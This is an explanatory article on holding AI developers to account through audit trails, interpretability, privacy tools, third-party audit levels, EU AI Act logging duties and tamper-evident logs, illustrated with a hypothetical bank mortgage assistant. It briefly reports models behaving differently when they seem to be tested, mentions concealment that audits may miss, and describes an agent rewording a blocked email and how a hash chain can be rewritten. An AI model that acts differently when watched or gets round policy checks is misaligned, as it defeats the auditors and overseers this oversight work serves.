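# Audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning as means of holding AI developers to account

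## Which claims about AI need checking, and what software can contribute

Accountability for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that someone can establish what the system or its makers did, judge it against a rule, and assign responsibility. AI developers make many claims relevant to this, such as that a new version passed its review, that a model has no concealed aim, or that personal data stays private. Most of these claims concern events inside the company or the software, where customers, regulators and courts cannot look. Researchers have proposed several kinds of software to help outsiders check them. Audit trails are time-ordered records of events and decisions in building and running a system. Interpretability covers methods for explaining a model's outputs or reading its internal workings. Privacy-preserving machine learning protects the data that goes into a model, and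 sometimes the model as well.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability from auditability and auditing. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to hold it, or the people behind it, to account. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct what happened, check it against policy and assign responsibility. In the paper's example, a company's AI system reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper argues that with most systems now in use, nobody could say with confidence what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. It also argues that a system cannot be accountable without being auditable, and it divides auditability into five conditions,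 including that the record is complete enough and that nobody has altered it. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however, because a company can keep flawless records that no one with any authority reads.

### A mortgage assistant and three claims about it

A hypothetical bank offers its customers a mortgage assistant built on a language model, a neural network that predicts what text should follow the text it is given. A neural network is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. The bank took a model that another company had trained on general text and trained it further on its own past mortgage files. When a customer types a question, the network computes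 a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce an answer. The assistant is also an agent, meaning that the model can act through other software as well as write. It looks up the customer's account, runs a rate calculator and files applications.

The bank claims that its risk committee approved this version of the assistant before release, that the assistant has no hidden tendency to favour certain products, such as the loans that earn the bank most, and that nobody can recover a customer's record from it.

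A customer or a journalist has only black-box access to the assistant, which means they can see its inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Black-box access is a poor way to check the bank's claims. An approval leaves no trace in the assistant's answers, and a failed attempt to extract a customer's record shows only that one attempt failed. A thousand even-handed recommendations do not rule out a bias that appears only with customers close to retirement, or a model that behaves better when it appears to be under test. That last possibility is a practical worry. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended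 to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that of newer models no longer does.

A bank could show an auditor one model and run another, so a claim about "this version" has to identify the exact file. Some simple cryptographic tools can help. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which anyone can compute by a fixed public procedure. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change, even to a single weight, gives a different one. If the committee's minutes contain the hash of the model it approved, an auditor who holds the running model can recompute the hash and compare. A digital signature ties a document to a signer. The committee's chair computes it from the minutes with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key, but nobody can forge it without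 the secret key. A commitment is a published value that binds the bank to a model it keeps hidden. In a simple scheme, the bank hashes the model together with a secret random number and publishes the result. Outsiders learn nothing about the weights from that value, but if the bank later has to produce the model and the random number, a substituted model will not match it. These tools establish which file is meant and who signed for it, but not whether the committee did its job.

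### Why a developer's word is weak evidence

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and if people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. Some of the developers' statements it lists come close, such as a promise to follow data protocols that the company has already specified, but a promise to act in line with society's interests does not. The paper borrows a scheme from safety engineering that separates claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence can come from testing, the design or the history of development, and an argument has to connect it to the claim. In the bank's case, a thousand test conversations would be evidence that the assistant does not favour certain products. The argument would be that those conversations resemble real customers' conversations, and a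 critic would challenge that resemblance.

The bank's own assurance is also evidence, though weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for discounting what developers report about themselves. First, developers cannot foresee every risk of what they build, and a close-knit team may dismiss its own doubts. Second, the company that decides whether a system is too risky to release also profits from releasing it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Readers of a published result seldom learn the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

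Independent critics, by contrast, usually have no stake in the outcome but too little access to reach a conclusion. Publishing everything would not be a sensible solution. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information behind its safety decisions would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. A company has an obvious interest in making that argument, but it can still be valid, as it would be for a bank asked to publish its customers' files.

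Other industries get around the problem with third-party auditors. An auditor is anyone who checks a claim, whether inside or outside the company. A third-party auditor is independent of the company, sees restricted material in confidence, and tells the public what the material supports. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes the auditor as either testifying that a claim is true or releasing the underlying information in anonymous or aggregated form. The paper adds that auditing builds trust only if people trust the auditors and a company that fails an audit suffers for it.

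### The 2020 report and its software mechanisms

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and had 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. It started from dissatisfaction with ethics principles. More than 80 organisations had published some, but outsiders could seldom tell whether a company's conduct matched them. In the paper's comparison, airline passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technology around an aircraft maker, not on its publicity about safety. Brundage and colleagues looked for equivalents in AI and sorted them into institutions, software and hardware.

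The institutional mechanisms, which are meant to shape people's incentives, are third-party auditing, red-team exercises (in which a team attacks a system to find its weak points), rewards for outsiders who report bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about accidents. The hardware recommendations are security features for AI chips, such as secure enclaves that keep data hidden from a machine's owner, detailed accounting of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics' computing so that they can test industry's claims. The software mechanisms concern the properties of particular AI systems, and for each the paper identifies a problem and makes a recommendation.

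AI systems had no audit trail, meaning a traceable log of the steps from defining the problem through design and development to operation, so nobody could be held to later claims about them. Airliners, by contrast, carry flight recorders that capture many kinds of data every second. Much of the raw material for AI audit trails already existed, including code changes, logs of training runs and model outputs. But the field had no agreed standard for which records to keep, comparable to IEC 61508, a functional safety standard used in the nuclear industry and others. Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, and that they publish the standards free of charge. The bank's claim that its committee approved this version depends on such records.

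Interpretability posed a harder problem because researchers did not agree on what the word meant. A regulator may want to understand how a model behaves over the whole range of inputs, while a customer refused a loan wants to know why, and what to change before applying again. The paper gave bank loans as a case where interpretability matters more than usual for that reason, and treated it as less important where a model had a long record of good performance. It required a method to give users enough insight into how the model reaches its predictions, and to give faithful explanations, meaning ones that match what actually caused the output. Surveys can measure whether users gain enough insight. Faithfulness is much harder to test because nobody has an independent account of the model's workings to compare the explanation with.

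"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) therefore warned that interpretability research could serve "unjustified trust" if people used it to give clear explanations of systems that do not allow any. The danger is greatest where an explanation is convincing. A customer who hears that her income decided the matter will probably stop asking, whether or not her income had anything to do with it. Avin and colleagues later added that developers might deliberately offer misleading explanations of their own systems. The 2020 report recommended that AI organisations and funders support interpretability research with a focus on risk assessment and auditing. This call for research suggests that the methods were then far from able to support a claim like the bank's, that its assistant has no hidden favourites.

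Of the three approaches, privacy-preserving machine learning had the most developed tools, but too few people could use them. Brundage and colleagues distinguished several ways sensitive information can escape. An untrustworthy employee or an intruder may get at the raw data, someone may extract the data from the finished model, or a thief may take the model itself. No single technique prevents all of these. Federated learning guards against the first by leaving raw data with its holders and sending only updates to the model, but the finished model can still have memorised some of its training data. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases, addresses memorisation but not theft of the model. For theft, they looked to computation on encrypted data, which is considerably slower. They found no common standards for comparing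 these techniques, and mostly a few large companies had the skills to apply them, so they asked developers to build and share tools that include measures of performance against common standards.

They also noted that experts and the public may mean different things by "private", a difficulty that better tools would not remove. Many people would expect an outsider with access to a dataset to learn nothing about them that he could not have learned without it. Differential privacy guarantees only that, within a limit the designer sets, an outsider cannot tell whether a given person's record was in the data. Suppose the bank's files show that self-employed borrowers in one town often fall behind on their payments. A lender who learns this will think worse of every self-employed applicant from that town, including those whose files the bank never held. Those applicants may feel exposed even though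 the guarantee holds. The bank's claim that nobody can recover a customer's record is more definite than a claim that its assistant is "private", but it does not cover such inferences.

### From single mechanisms to audits of whole companies

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) listed third-party auditing as one of ten mechanisms for making claims about AI verifiable, and recommended only a task force to study it. Miles Brundage, the lead author, has since made auditing his main work. He left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that launched in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that it makes no sense for companies to check their own work, whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one.

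*Frontier AI Auditing*, published with the launch, covers companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including systems used only internally, because a harmless test result for one model is little evidence about the company's other systems. It also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much a sceptic can rely on them.

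| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What can escape it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
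| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

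Brundage and colleagues proposed AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, and the costs are their own loose estimates. The upper levels differ from the lower ones in how much honesty they assume. Auditors at AAL-1 take the company's statements largely at face value, and at AAL-2 they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, discussed such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

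Auditors in this scheme work with the software mechanisms from 2020. At AAL-2, an auditor reads release checklists and checks that the audited model is the one deployed. AAL-3 requires extensive interpretability research, and AAL-4 requires logs that reveal tampering across the company's whole infrastructure.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Critics whom Krywko interviewed doubted that evaluators who work and socialise with the staff would stay impartial. They also objected to Anthropic's keeping a right to redact sensitive material, though Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called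 for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on what they find. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for covert scheming, suggested in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators should try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims.

By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

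## What an AI audit trail records, and what the law requires

Outside evaluators can examine only what a company has kept. Suppose the bank's risk committee approved the mortgage assistant by email in March, and an engineer replaced the model with a slightly newer version the night before launch. An auditor who arrives a year later may find the email and the newer model, but nothing that connects the two. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail that would connect them, covering the whole life of a language model. One of the paper's two worked cases is a bank's mortgage assistant much like this one.

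### From training data to incident reports

Each entry in the trail describes one event. Most events are software actions, such as starting a training run, which small pieces of code attached to the engineers' existing tools record automatically. The rest are decisions, which people enter themselves. The table lists events in the assistant's lifecycle, in order. Fine-tuning, in the third row, means that the bank trained the model further on the bank's own mortgage files.

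| Stage | Events | Fields in the entry | Decisions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Registration of a dataset | Source, version, licence, number of rows, filtering | Approval to use the data; waivers for particular sources |
| Base model | Choice of a model to build on | Name and release, how the company obtained it, licence limits, intended and excluded uses | Who owns the project; permission to proceed |
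| Fine-tuning | Start and end of training, each pass through the data, each saved copy | Dataset and code versions, training settings, error rates, hash of the model | Approval of the data for this purpose |
| Evaluation | Each round of tests | Test suite and version, results, known limitations | Attestation that testing was complete |
| Release | Launch, change in who can use the system, change of settings | Model version, time and place, standing instructions to the model, tools it can reach, safety filters | Approval to launch, with any conditions |
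| Monitoring | Use, triggered safety filters, drift in behaviour, incidents | Time and volume of use, hashes of requests and answers, who handled an incident and how | Decision to patch, suspend or withdraw; approval of the fix |

Entries also include identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment they concern, so an auditor can pull out everything about one version of the assistant and read it in order. Without the identifiers, the bank may have the same facts, but scattered across training software, configuration files and email threads, as Ojewale and colleagues report of many current deployments.

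The last column is the more unusual part of the proposal. An approval authorises a step, such as using a dataset or opening the assistant to more customers. A waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a signed statement, for instance that the licence covers the data. Suppose the bank launches before it has finished testing the assistant on self-employed borrowers. A purely technical log would show an auditor that the launch happened and the test did not, but not whether someone had accepted the risk or nobody had noticed it. A waiver entry records who accepted the risk and why, and sets an end date, so it becomes evidence against the bank if the test has still not been run by then.

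An approval entry for the assistant might look like this (the values are invented):

```
{
  "event_id": "evt-004817",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-12T15:42:08Z",
  "system": "approval-form",
  "actor": "chair, model risk committee",
  "event_type": "Approval",
  "model_id": "mortgage-assistant-2.3",
  "dataset_id": "mortgage-files-2025-11",
  "deployment_id": "web-pilot",
  "details": {
    "decision": "release to customers",
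    "rationale": "test results met the committee's thresholds",
    "constraints": "existing customers only; 5% of web traffic",
    "references": ["evaluation report 118", "risk assessment 77"],
    "model_hash": "9f2c..."
  },
  "prev_hash": "41d8...",
  "curr_hash": "c07e...",
  "sig": "a3b5..."
}
```

All entries share the outer fields, but the contents of "details" depend on the type of event. The constraints matter as much as the approval. If a later entry shows that the assistant was deployed to a fifth of the bank's web customers, the bank has exceeded a limit its own committee set. The engineer's late replacement would not match the model's recorded hash. The last three fields, two hashes and a signature, help an auditor detect later changes to the record.

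Many developers already keep model cards and experiment trackers, which contain some of the information that belongs in an audit trail. A model card is a short description of a model's abilities, training data, test results and limits. Staff usually compile it by hand for a release, and it describes the model as it was then. If the bank rewrites the assistant's standing instructions in June, its model card from March won't help explain what the assistant did in July. An experiment tracker is software that stores the settings, data and results of each training run so that engineers can compare and repeat them. It holds far more detail than a model card, but seldom shows who approved the result or on what conditions. Ojewale and colleagues would keep feeding the tracker's data into the audit trail and add a record of decisions such as these approvals.

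The bank did not train the underlying model, and the company that did is unlikely to hand over its training records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company keep its own trail and publish signed pointers to particular entries, along with a few harmless details such as a model's version and hash. The bank's auditor could then confirm that the model's maker holds a record of, for example, a safety evaluation of this exact model. The auditor would still need the maker's permission to read the evaluation.

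Protecting customers' privacy requires a similar compromise. The trail can hold hashes of customers' messages, while the messages are kept in a separate log with stricter access. A customer who has saved the exact text of a conversation can show that it matches the hashes, but nobody can read the conversation from the trail alone.

There is little evidence that audit trails would work in practice. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library that attaches to common training software with a few lines of code, which supports their view that the technical entries take little work to collect. They leave to future research whether such records change how developers behave, and how auditors would use them.

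### Five conditions for auditing an agent

The bank's assistant is also an agent, and the table omits much of what it does for a customer. Nian and colleagues criticise the proposal for this. Its event types include the start of fine-tuning, but not an agent's call to a tool, a retry after a failure, or a task that one agent hands to another. Nian and colleagues' own framework begins with the verdict that an auditor has to reach. The verdict covers the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part of the verdict depends on one condition.

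Recoverable actions come first. The relevant actions are those that a policy might concern, such as database queries, file changes, payments and approvals, and not everything that happens inside the model. Nian and colleagues measure two things about them:

- action coverage = relevant actions with any entry ÷ all relevant actions
- record fidelity = the average, over the actions that have an entry, of needed fields kept ÷ needed fields

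If the assistant takes four relevant actions and the log records three, coverage is 0.75. If each of those entries keeps two of the five fields needed to reconstruct the action, fidelity is 0.4. A log that records every database query but omits the queries' contents and results has perfect coverage and almost no fidelity.

Lifecycle coverage concerns whether the log records the phases of a run around those actions. For the email that disclosed too much, the log might show the query and the email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent reworded it and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the two actions cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the rules. Nian and colleagues measure the share of phases recorded and the number of steps in the missing ones, because a log that misses one phase in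 ten scores 0.9 on the first measure whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand. Neither measure distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Making that distinction may require explicit markers at the start and end of every phase.

A policy is checkable if the record contains enough information for a machine to decide whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural rules, such as a ban on sending a certain class of data to an outside service before removing personal details. They exclude rules such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because checking compliance would require judgement about meaning.

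Responsibility is attributable only if the auditor can trace an action from whatever carried it out back to whoever started it. The bank's assistant might pass a task to a second agent, which picks an add-on from another company, which in turn calls an outside service. If the log records only the last call, the auditor can tell which program made it but not why. The remaining condition is intact evidence, and the other four depend on it. Nian and colleagues grade it from level 0, where anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed, through append-only and hash-chained records, to level 3, where digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

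The paper keeps the five conditions separate because a log can satisfy four of them and fail the fifth. It gives no formal proof that the list is complete, and allows that agents with physical bodies might need more conditions. It treats privacy as a limit on how to collect evidence, not as a sixth condition. This is difficult for a bank, because the fields that make an action recoverable are often the customer's own details.

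### How one missing field can leave a rule undecidable

Under this framework, a structural rule can have three outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record does not settle the matter. Nian and colleagues prove a small result about the third outcome. For a rule π, let F be the set of fields needed to decide it, and S the steps of the run whose entries could supply those fields. The rule is decidable only if every field in F appears in the entry for at least one step in S. Otherwise, π is undecidable from that log, however many other entries it has.

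One of their examples is the rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. Suppose the rule applies to the tool the bank's assistant uses to file mortgage applications. Checking compliance requires knowing whether the assistant used the tool, when it did so, which action the customer approved, and when she approved it. If the assistant filed her application at 14:03:20, it complied if she had approved the filing at 14:03:05, but not if she approved it only at 14:07.

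Suppose the log's designers left out the third field, so that an approval entry contains only the word "approved" and a time. The assistant had asked her for permission both to run a credit check and to file. The log has an approval at 14:03:05 and a filing fifteen seconds later, which looks like compliance. But she may have approved only the credit check. The log would be the same in either case, so the auditor cannot tell which happened. More entries of the same kind would not help, nor would a guarantee that nobody altered them.

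The proof is a few lines long, and Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep. It matters because a developer chooses which fields to record long before anyone knows which incident an auditor will investigate. The developer therefore has to start with the rules it expects to answer for and work out which fields they require. The profiles that Ojewale and colleagues propose for different sectors are a step in that direction. A profile might require that before any launch there is an approval covering that model and deployment, and software can check this condition.

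Recording the necessary fields doesn't have to slow an agent much. Some of the same researchers built software that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules and logs the tool, its inputs and output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, the software added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The software was more reliable at recording which program made each call than at recording the chain of delegation behind the call.

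Nian and colleagues also scanned six prominent open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 findings, of which 269 were rated critical and 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. These are security flaws, not gaps in logging. The researchers argue that a project which neglects basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. They also used their own scanner, which placed only 134 of the findings in its highest band of confidence. When they ran a later version on a seventh project, the assistant OpenClaw, an automatic filter dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because the scanner had flagged deliberate design choices. The scan is therefore weak evidence about audit trails. Their comparison of published approaches to overseeing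 agents is more relevant. Apart from their own framework, none fully met all five conditions, and only two offered any protection against tampering.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including credit assessment and uses in employment, education and law enforcement. An assistant that only explains a bank's mortgages probably falls outside the list, but one that works out whether a customer can afford a loan is much more likely to fall within it.

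*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, monitoring by the provider after the system goes on the market, and monitoring by the deployer. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. The bank could well be both provider and deployer.

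For most systems the article names no particular events or fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, where software picks people out at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. There the log must contain at least

- the date and time at which each use began and ended,
- the reference database that the system searched,
- the input data that led to a match, and
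- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item lets an auditor check compliance with another rule. With some exceptions, the Act forbids anyone to act on such a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, and without their names in the log nobody could later establish whether they had. The minimum log need not include input that produced no match, so it would not help an auditor identify people the system had missed.

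Article 19, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs, and *Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to do so. Both must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. A mortgage borrower may not find out that the loan does not suit her until the interest rate changes years later, so for the bank the appropriate period, or the financial rules, would matter more than the six-month minimum.

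Article 12 is much narrower than the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose. It covers what the system records automatically, which does not obviously include a committee's approval or waiver. The Act covers technical documentation and quality management in separate articles. Article 12 itself also does not require the log to be tamper-evident.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For AI built into products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council gave delays in technical standards as one reason for the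 change.

### The unfinished standards

Two of the standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, concern logging in AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international bodies settle the technical content and the European text fits it to the AI Act. By early June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out to national standards bodies for comment.

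The European text will have the more direct legal effect of the two. Once it is published, the European Commission will check it against the Act and, if satisfied, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it will then have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they comply with the matching parts of the Act unless someone shows otherwise. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which leaves six months before the first deadline for the Commission to review the text and for companies to adapt.

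CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* answers some questions that Article 12 leaves open. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur, so a missing approval could count. It defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone could identify and attribute the harm, which may be much longer than six months.

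VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft called for logging in routine operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene, and the contents it listed included failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations to a person. These are largely the phases that Nian and colleagues found missing from agents' records. The draft imposed no fixed format and offered only a sample data structure that companies could adapt. That flexibility is understandable in a standard meant for everything from chatbots to factory sensors, but it means that a company could follow the standard and still omit information needed to settle a later dispute.

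### A closed list for automated cars

Regulators of automated driving took the opposite course. UN Regulation 157 governs systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires a recorder, separate from the one that captures the physics of a crash, which must log at least these events:

- activation of the system
- deactivation, and whether the driver used the switch, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake
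- a demand that the driver take over, with the reason, such as a planned end of the route section, an unplanned event, an absent or unresponsive driver, or a system failure
- reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start and the end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a trigger of the crash recorder
- a detected collision
- the start of a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop because the driver has not responded
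- a severe failure of the system or of the vehicle

Later amendments added lane changes. Each entry records the event type, the reason where one applies, the date, and the time to within a second. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running.

The regulators could write such a list because their main question was whether the car or the driver was in control at a given moment, and a dozen or so kinds of event are enough to answer it. No one has an equivalent list for a mortgage assistant, which may fail by wording a sentence poorly. Even for cars, an investigator who learns from these entries that the system was steering at the moment of a collision would need other evidence to judge whether it steered well.

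### Documents, incident reports and audits in three US states

Three American states regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models rather than particular uses of AI, and most of the duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

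New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework and shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to do so.

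These laws would not require the bank to record anything, and for developers they focus on policies and incidents rather than the running log that Article 12 requires. The Illinois audits may still create demand for audit trails, because an auditor judging whether a developer followed its own framework will want to know who approved a release, on what evidence and with what exceptions.

### An unsuitable mortgage

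In the case Ojewale and colleagues describe, a customer follows the assistant's advice, and the bank's underwriters later tell her that the mortgage it recommended does not suit her income and risk profile. A complete trail would let the bank establish which version of the assistant was in use when it advised her, what instructions it had, whether the committee had approved it for customers like her, and who had changed what in the weeks before.

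An audit trail establishes the order of events but not their cause, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show why the assistant recommended that mortgage. If someone rewrote the assistant's instructions two days before the conversation, the order of the entries would make the change a possible cause but wouldn't prove it was one. The bank could put her question to the assistant under both sets of instructions and compare the answers, but only because the trail identifies both sets.

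A faultless trail would show the bank who had approved the list of tests, but it would not mean that the assistant was safe or fair. The assistant could have every approval and pass every test while steering self-employed customers towards more expensive loans, because the committee had never asked for a test of that.

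## How a log is made tamper-evident

An audit trail wouldn't help the mortgage customer much if the bank could quietly edit it after she complained. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such an edit, though it can't prevent one. Most tamper-evident logs start from the parts that ended the committee's approval entry, two hashes and a signature. These work well against an intruder or a rogue employee, but they do almost nothing against the log's owner until someone outside the company holds a copy of a hash.

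### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the previous entry's hash as well as the entry itself. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

and the first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. Suppose the bank's trail has three entries, and the bank launched the assistant more widely than its committee allowed. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long. A real one, from the widely used SHA-256 function, takes up 32 bytes.

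```
h1 = H(start, "evaluation report 118 filed")      = 41d8
h2 = H(41d8,  "approved for 5% of web traffic")   = c07e
h3 = H(c07e,  "launched to 20% of web traffic")   = 5b19
```

After the complaint, someone at the bank changes "5%" in the second entry to "20%". An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash now gets e3f2, which doesn't match the stored c07e. The culprit can overwrite c07e with e3f2, but the third hash was computed from c07e, so the mismatch moves to the third entry. If the culprit also replaces the third hash with its recomputed value, say 8a60, the altered log has no mismatches. A longer log has more hashes to recompute, but an ordinary computer can calculate millions in a few seconds, and doing so requires no secret information.

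A chain on its own therefore protects the log only from people who can change an entry but can't rewrite everything after it. It is useful mainly because one short number represents the whole log. Anyone who noted 5b19 before an entry was changed can detect the change, because in practice nobody can find a different set of entries that produces the same number.

### Signatures and keys that expire

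If each hash is signed, someone without the signing key, such as an engineer, could rewrite the log but couldn't sign the new hashes. The bank could do both because it holds the key. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on their integrity scale, but a valid signature establishes only that the bank vouched for this version of the log. The customer's lawyer could show that the bank had vouched for two incompatible histories only if the lawyer had kept an earlier signed hash to compare with the new one.

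An intruder might also steal the key. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a log whose key changes after every entry:

1. At the start, the logging machine shares a secret key, A₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the machine extends the hash chain and computes a short tag from the newest hash and the current key. Nobody can compute the right tag without the key.
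3. The machine then replaces the key with a hash of itself, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so he can't recover the earlier keys or forge the earlier tags. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can derive every key in turn and check every tag.

Bellare and Yee (2001) developed the theory of such keys in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, with audit logs as one application. The method is still in use. TII's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* describes a version for Linux computers that destroys old keys as it seals the log and verifies the seals every hour. However, mathematical proofs of security have not always been reliable in this field. Gutmann (2017) drew attention in *Security proofs prove non-failproof* to a paper that had broken three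 secure logging schemes, all of which had such proofs.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that their scheme can't stop an intruder who controls the machine from writing whatever he wants in new entries or deleting old ones. It can only reveal the deletion, and only when the trusted computer next communicates with the machine. Preventing deletion, they noted, requires something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The scheme also depends on the machine being trustworthy at the start, since a bank that planned to rewrite its log would keep a copy of the initial key, A₀.

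### Giving the hash to outsiders

The bank can't change a hash that it has already given to someone else. Suppose it sends the latest hash to its regulator every evening. The regulator receives 32 bytes, which reveal nothing about any customer. If an auditor recomputes the chain a year later and gets the value the regulator received on 12 March, then the log up to that point contains the same entries, in the same order, as it did that evening.

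Successive hashes also limit how far the bank can backdate an entry. If a waiver is dated 12 March but comes after the hash that the regulator received on 30 June, the bank must have added it after producing that hash. Within a single day, the bank can still rewrite that day's entries, because the regulator has no hash yet to compare them with. Publishing hashes more often shortens that window.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

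Checking a single entry against a hash chain is laborious because the auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the published hash, through everything the bank logged in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that checking a random entry in a log of 80 million would require sending about 800 megabytes of hashes. Their alternative, built on a structure called a Merkle tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

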